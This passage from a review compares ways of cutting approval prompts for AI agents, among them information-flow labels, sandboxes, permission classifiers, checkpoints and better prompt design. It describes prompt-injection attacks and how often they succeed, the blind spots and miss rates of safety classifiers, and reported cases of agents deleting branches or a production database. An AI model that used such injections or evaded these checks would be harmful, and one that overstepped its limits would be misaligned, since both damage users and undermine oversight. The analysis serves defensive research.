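| FIDES, asks when a call breaks the policy | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first agent asks about every consequential call, so its 52.0 approvals equal the total number of such calls. With the union rule, 22% of them could run without approval. Label creep doesn't mark every call, because calls made before the agent reads any untrusted data still don't need approval. Prudentia needed 86% fewer approvals than the first agent, although the two completed somewhat different tasks.

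The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES only 7.8, and Prudentia completed fewer tasks without asking for approval. A model seems to need to understand a policy to plan around it.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals because it asks the user to endorse data instead of individual actions. If an email contains a to-do list with 10 items, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can carry out all 10 without asking again. Under the cost model, this one prompt deserves closer reading than any of the 10 it replaces, because a mistake could cause more damage. But the user has to spot a malicious instruction in the email before seeing what the agent will do with it, and a careless endorsement removes every later check on the list. Kolluri and colleagues decided against similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a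 release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Depending on the model and site, hidden instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, and it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. No attacks succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. This was an easy case for Prudentia because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what other people have written.

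The approval counts are probably too low for real use because they include only completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues noticed that in most failed attempts the agent kept trying calls that broke the policy, and a user would have faced those prompts too. Even the baseline agent, which asked about every consequential call, needed only about 0.7 approvals per completed AgentDojo task, compared with nine and 13 in the two tests of Microsoft's code editor. The benchmark therefore shows that labels can remove questions, but its users would hardly have been overwhelmed even without labels.

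### Asking once who may receive the data

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, a system in which the user decides whether a particular piece of data may go to a particular recipient, instead of approving a tool call. GAAP then applies that decision to later calls.

The agent writes its plan as a series of simple instructions that refer to private data by name, such as "date of birth". GAAP runs the plan and tracks which data each step uses. Before a call sends anything out, GAAP looks up the data and the recipient in a permissions database. If the user has already allowed or refused that pairing, GAAP applies that decision. Otherwise it asks the user, for example, whether the agent may email the contents of one named file to one named address. It saves the answer unless the user allows the transfer just once.

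GAAP can only ask such a specific question if it has a description of each tool. For an email tool, the description can say that the recipient is the address in the "to" field. Without these descriptions, GAAP would have to ask whether the user wants to share everything on the computer with everyone reachable by email.

GAAP also logs what it has sent to each service. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number while checking in for a flight, and the user later asks the agent to email the confirmation to a friend. GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive that number. A user asked to approve "send confirmation" could easily forget that the number might be in it.

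Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none got private data out of GAAP. All seven worked at least once on an agent without protection. Five worked at least once when a language model judged each call, and five worked at least once against Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy from trusted information. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn.

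The researchers counted requests to the user across 100 tasks, the original 20 plus 80 variations written by a language model. Saved permissions reduced these requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and from 57 to seven in one early task. Conseca made only 0.2 requests per task because it often classified disclosures as safe without asking the user, and some of those classifications let attacks through.

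The variations reused similar tools and data, which favours a system that remembers answers. People whose tasks vary more would be asked more often. A saved answer is also a standing permission, though a much narrower one than permission to run any Python program. If someone allows a disclosure without reading the question, GAAP will keep allowing it until they revoke the permission.

GAAP protects only data privacy. It would not stop a hijacked agent from deleting a calendar or ordering the wrong ingredients, as long as the agent disclosed only what the user had allowed.

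### How real users would answer

None of the evaluations of RTBAS, FIDES, Prudentia or GAAP included participants to answer the questions. RTBAS skipped suspicious calls on AgentDojo, and FIDES blocked them. For Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every call caused by an injection. For GAAP, the researchers scripted most of the answers and handled the rest by hand. On two of the three benchmarks, they assumed that the user approved everything.

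This assumption matters most for systems that ask the user for approval. The user's attention makes no difference when FIDES blocks a call, but when Prudentia asks about the same call, its protection depends on the user's answer. If users refused 13.6% of injected calls, as Anthropic's paid testers did with a planted command, most of the attacks that reached a prompt would succeed.

People might do better with fewer prompts, as the filter arithmetic suggests, but nearly all the remaining prompts would be for harmless actions. If one prompt in 10,000 were for a harmful action, removing 86% of the prompts without losing any harmful ones would raise that share to about one in 1,400. A user could work for months without seeing an attack, so people would still learn to say yes.

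Labels could also make the agent's questions easier to answer. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and who may read it, but they left the design of these prompts to future work. The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers caught more malicious requests when they could see the agent's earlier steps. When an agent copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, a label on the rows would have followed them into the file and could have triggered a specific warning when the agent tried to send the file to the auditor. But somebody would first have had to label the rows as off limits to the auditor.

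Even perfect labels would not flag many of the harmful actions in Anthropic's internal log. The agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction was acting on a trusted request, so it would have passed an integrity check without triggering a prompt. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against a model's own mistakes. A developer who used labels to remove approval prompts would need another safeguard against an overeager agent.

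Coding agents produce many of the prompts that people complain about, and they are also among the hardest agents to label. GAAP and FIDES work with tools whose inputs have clear meanings, such as an email's recipient. Stanley and colleagues restricted GAAP to personal assistants partly because coding agents write shell scripts as they go, and it is harder to work out what those scripts send to outside services. A cautious system would have to ask about an opaque command like `python3 setup.py` nearly every time.

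## Sandboxes, classifiers, plan approval and better prompts

An agent can safely run an opaque command like `python3 setup.py` if the command cannot reach anything valuable. A sandbox limits what commands can reach, so many of them no longer need the user's approval. A permission classifier approves or denies requests in the user's place. Other designs still ask the user, but at better moments, about larger decisions or with more informative prompts.

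### Limiting what a command can reach

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox sets file and network boundaries before the work starts, so the agent does not have to ask about each shell command. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, commands can read and write in the project's folder but cannot modify files outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays their traffic, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the agent can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both boundaries on each command and on any program it starts. If the agent needs something outside these boundaries, Claude Code asks the user.

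A malicious build script can run when a developer types `cargo build`. Even if nobody recognised the attack, the sandbox would stop the script from changing the user's command-line settings, because they lie outside the project folder. If the script could read the user's private login key, it still could not send the key to an unapproved server.

Both boundaries are necessary. Without the network boundary, the script could send out any secret it could read. Without the file boundary, it could add a command to a settings file that would later run outside the sandbox.

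According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. The cost model's example developer received 300 prompts a day and had time to read 60. An 84% cut would leave 48, so the developer could read them all. The reduction will be smaller for work that constantly needs outside services, and the 84% figure measures the drop in interruptions, not in harmful actions.

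The main drawback of sandboxing is the work of configuring exceptions. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A project that downloads packages, tests against a company database and deploys to a cloud service might need three exceptions. Each exception is a standing permission that may be too broad. Wang and colleagues note that such boundaries tend to widen over time, since products offer no principled way to narrow them. They attribute a 2025 incident, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database, to a sandbox configuration that allowed changes to production during a development task.

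Even a sensible exception leaves some risk. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can still leak data it can read if it has any network access, and can still damage code in a folder it can write to. The agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction could have done so inside a sandbox that allowed access to the code server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

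A sandbox may also make people less careful. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to permission requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for actions inside the sandbox, but most of the remaining prompts are requests to go outside it.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode handles tool calls in three ways, Anthropic explains.

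1. Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the permission classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

Auto mode ignores very broad standing permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

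The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. For example, "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a remote server, because the user may have meant only local copies.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it directly. A separate check scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them. But the classifier has less context, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented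 it.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model reconsiders the call step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
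| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminates most unnecessary blocks but more than doubles the share of overeager actions missed. Anthropic could instead have sent every flagged call to the user. The user would then have been asked about one harmless call in 12, and would have had to refuse about 89% of the flagged overeager actions to catch as many as the second stage does. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best prompt caught 76% of malicious requests, even though they expected trouble.

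Unlike the classifier, the user knows what they meant to authorize. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A short question about whether "clean up the PR" included overwriting the project's shared history might therefore work better than a general approval prompt.

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach, and the user can keep working. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This stops an agent that keeps trying something harmful and lets the user continue a task that the classifier has misjudged. The prompts that follow should be more worth reading than most, though a user who has been away for hours may have forgotten the details of the task.

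Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. This evidence is weak because false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include a block.

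### Harm in flagged sessions

In a staged test, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, most of which paid testers approved. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The rate of serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend partly on how many sessions were flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic did not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

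The bias could also run the other way. If auto-mode sessions are longer, the agent has more chances to cause harm, so the lower rate would understate the improvement.

"Manual approval" also left some actions unreviewed, because about half of Claude Code's command-line users had rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so some of its advantage may come from checking commands that would otherwise have run unreviewed, rather than from judging better than a person. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval in ordinary use, but weak evidence about how it compares with careful review.

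Some users still return to careful review for certain work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who checks each call by hand when changing production systems, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. A manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they don't show how common such review is.

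### Is a filter that sometimes misses good enough?

In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment would still have run. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents. An agent might follow one package's instructions to install a second package for testing, and the second package might then steal data. The installation looks like ordinary development, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to keep harmful tools and valuable data out of the agent's reach.

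The objection is strongest when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 69%. The limit of three blocks in a row would reduce this to about 30% if the attempts came one after another. Real attempts are not independent, because a command that fools the classifier once will probably fool it again. Still, a filter with even a small miss rate cannot guarantee safety.

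Anthropic replies that the filter's value depends on what it replaces. For users who had turned off all checks, catching 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement. For someone who carefully reviews every action, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression". Since many users have turned off some of their prompts and most testers approved the planted command, the first kind of user is probably much more common than the second.

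This is a good argument for auto mode over ordinary approval prompts, but it does not fully answer Willison, because attackers look for the actions a filter misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

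Classifiers and fixed limits can be used together. InfoQ reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits on files, networks and execution rather than relying only on prompts or safeguards in the model. A sandbox can rule out some kinds of harm entirely, and a classifier can check the actions that the sandbox has to permit, such as sending code to an approved server.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

When a command needs to go outside Codex's sandbox, Auto-review can approve or refuse the request instead of the user. If its 99.1% approval rate applied to the 720 requests in the snapshot described by Trębacz and colleagues, it would have refused six or seven. The approval rate does not measure how many harmful requests Auto-review catches.

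Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Auto-review with auto mode in July 2026. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, with these results:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

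Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test can't show how much auto mode helps, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without it. If three models each faced 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate is only two successes. The table therefore mostly compares models rather than automatic reviewers.

The comparison was also somewhat artificial because both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser tools. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review.

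### Choosing when to stop

A user who checks an agent's work only at the end may find that an early mistake has ruined the later steps. Checking every step avoids this but takes a lot of time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the checkpoints that minimise the total time to complete a task correctly.

They began by watching eight people use agents. People usually checked the result, looked back for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. The model adds up the time for each of these. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that the first mistake comes *m* steps after the last checkpoint is

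*p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*)

In the researchers' shopping task, the agent took eight steps of about 20 seconds each and got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it had a 34% chance of completing the task without a mistake. If it goes wrong at step two and the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 160 seconds on the first attempt and another 140 seconds redoing seven steps. With a checkpoint after step four, it redoes three steps before continuing, and its total working time falls from 300 seconds to 220. The checkpoint is worthwhile if the expected time saved exceeds the time people spend on the extra check. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best set of checkpoints.

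They tested these schedules with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedules cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early, but only 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the checkpoints added 4.5% to the completion time.

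This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can be better than a single check at the end, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare them with a prompt for every tool call, and they measured time rather than security. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look carefully.

The model also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but redoing a step can't undo a password leak. Under the model, agents need fewer checks as they become more accurate, even if their remaining mistakes are disastrous. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions and having the model account for more than time.

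### Approving a plan or a kind of action

Approving a plan moves the decision to the start of the task and replaces many small questions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so approval is clearly not a formality. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and the agent may later misread a file name or follow instructions hidden in a page it had not opened when it wrote the plan. Chen and colleagues found that plan-based supervision did little to help people stop the problematic actions that remained.

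Agents can also exceed a plan without breaking a permission. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent with access to a whole workspace was asked to change one project and changed others too. Approving the plan would have prevented this only if the software had then blocked edits to files outside the plan.

Tiered confirmation matches the level of supervision to the action. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, such as placing an order. On sensitive sites, such as email, it used a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively. It also declined some high-risk tasks. Tiering saves the user's attention for decisions that matter, but only if the system puts each action in the right tier. If it treats a dangerous action as routine, the user won't be asked to confirm it.

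People almost always examined these confirmation requests in the 22-person study of Operator, but the study did not compare tiered confirmation with other arrangements. Some other systems let the user edit a request as well as approve or refuse it, which could make mistakes easier to correct.

### Showing what an action would do

Even a rare, well-timed prompt can fail if it omits what the user needs to know, as with the request to send `report.csv` to an auditor in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

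Their new prompt begins with the user's original instruction, word for word. It then shows the exact file and recipient beside the file's history. A sentence above the buttons states the combined effect, here that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor, and links to the recorded steps behind it. The user decides whether that breaks the instruction. A separate monitor records the steps, so the agent cannot misdescribe its own actions.

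Each version of the prompt was tested by 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

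Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted benefit of reorganising the information was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point loss. The new prompt did not help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. People shown both the log and the new prompt approved 7 of 30 such requests.

Better prompts also take longer to read. Under the cost rule, with one harmful request in 1,000, reading the short prompt saves time on average if the average loss exceeds about 10 hours. The threshold rises to about 12 hours for the consequence-based prompt, because the reading time doubles while the catch rate rises by only two thirds. Someone trying to save time would therefore have slightly less reason to read the better prompt. It suits a system that has already removed most approval prompts.

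The monitor was useful even without a human reviewer. In tests with two small models, blocking everything it flagged or could not resolve reduced runs with an unauthorised action from 110 of 240 to 13. The agents completed 206 of 240 harmless runs, down from 214. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending only the unresolved cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing, but they have not tested this with users.

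Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether and how the user could undo an action. A prompt to delete a folder could mention that a backup exists, while one for an irreversible deletion would carry a stronger warning. Some of this information is already available, since auto mode's classifier checks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it. Claude Code could show the user what that check finds.

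This could cut the number of questions considerably. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of its public API appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask two or three questions in a day of 300 similar calls. But a reversible change to a live service can still harm thousands of customers before anyone reverses it. Salerno and colleagues based their proposal on interviews and a survey and have not tested it.

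Prompts also have to withstand deliberate manipulation, because attackers can try to exploit reviewers' fatigue and their trust in reassuring summaries.

### Learning from earlier answers

Software could ask users fewer questions by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an imagined assistant should share in various situations. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier answers and those of people who had answered similarly.

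The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 26% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other 74%.

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because people allowed 69% of the requests in the test. Approving every request would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the researchers' system when it had none of the user's earlier answers. With the full history, the system still wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

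The test also left out uncertain cases. Wu and colleagues used only answers in which people said they would always or never share the data, and excluded participants who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios. People would want to decide many real requests case by case, and these are probably harder to predict.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's behaviour when to ask for approval. It scores each action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its possible effects and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. High-scoring actions run silently, medium-scoring actions run but appear in a summary, and only the lowest-scoring actions require approval. Developers can set fixed limits that the score cannot override, and they can withdraw trust from one part of a project without resetting everything.

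The agent could treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust. Hedwig asks less often if a developer has approved at least 90% of past requests. Claude Code users approve 93% to 97%, so most of them would probably qualify, whether or not they had read the requests. A tired developer who approved a week of prompts without reading them could cause the agent to ask less often. The developer would then have fewer chances to refuse a request and correct the agent's estimate.

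Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help distinguish trust from fatigue, but Shukla and colleagues have not tested whether it does. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks, giving Hedwig invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer, and Claude Code written instructions instead. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model marked as needing approval, plus two others. Claude Code asked about two of the four. With the permissive history, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions. The test shows that Hedwig's mechanism responds to past answers, but it did not examine whether real developers' answers are a safe guide.

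### Which designs have the best evidence

The table ranks the designs from best to least supported.

| Design | Tested with people | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|
| Permission classifier | Compared with 1,053 testers on the same commands | Harm in flagged sessions |
| Prompts showing history and consequences | Catch rate, 80 people | No |
| Sandbox | No | Number of prompts |
| Plan approval | Problematic actions, 48 people | Rejection rate |
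| Scheduled checkpoints | Time and preference, 48 people | No |
| Learned permissions | Predictions of answers to imagined requests | No |
| Tiered confirmation | Attention to confirmations, 22 people | No |
| Showing reversibility | Only proposed | No |

Classifiers come first because Anthropic measured their catch rate and the harm in real sessions, though it was testing its own product. Consequence-based prompts have the best evidence of improving how people review requests, but the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes and half of its requests were malicious. Changing a warning's appearance was tested for longer, and it slowed the decline in students' catch rate over three weeks.

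Sandboxes rank above designs with more human testing because their protection does not depend on the user's attention. Engineers can check whether a sandbox blocks a forbidden connection without recruiting study participants, but they need data on user behavior to know how often people will add exceptions that make the sandbox useless.

Filtering out routine prompts should make people read the rest more carefully, but the evidence for this is weak. In Yan's small test, filtering did not help people block more overreach. A better test would plant dangerous requests among the few prompts left by a sandbox and a classifier, and follow the same users for months.
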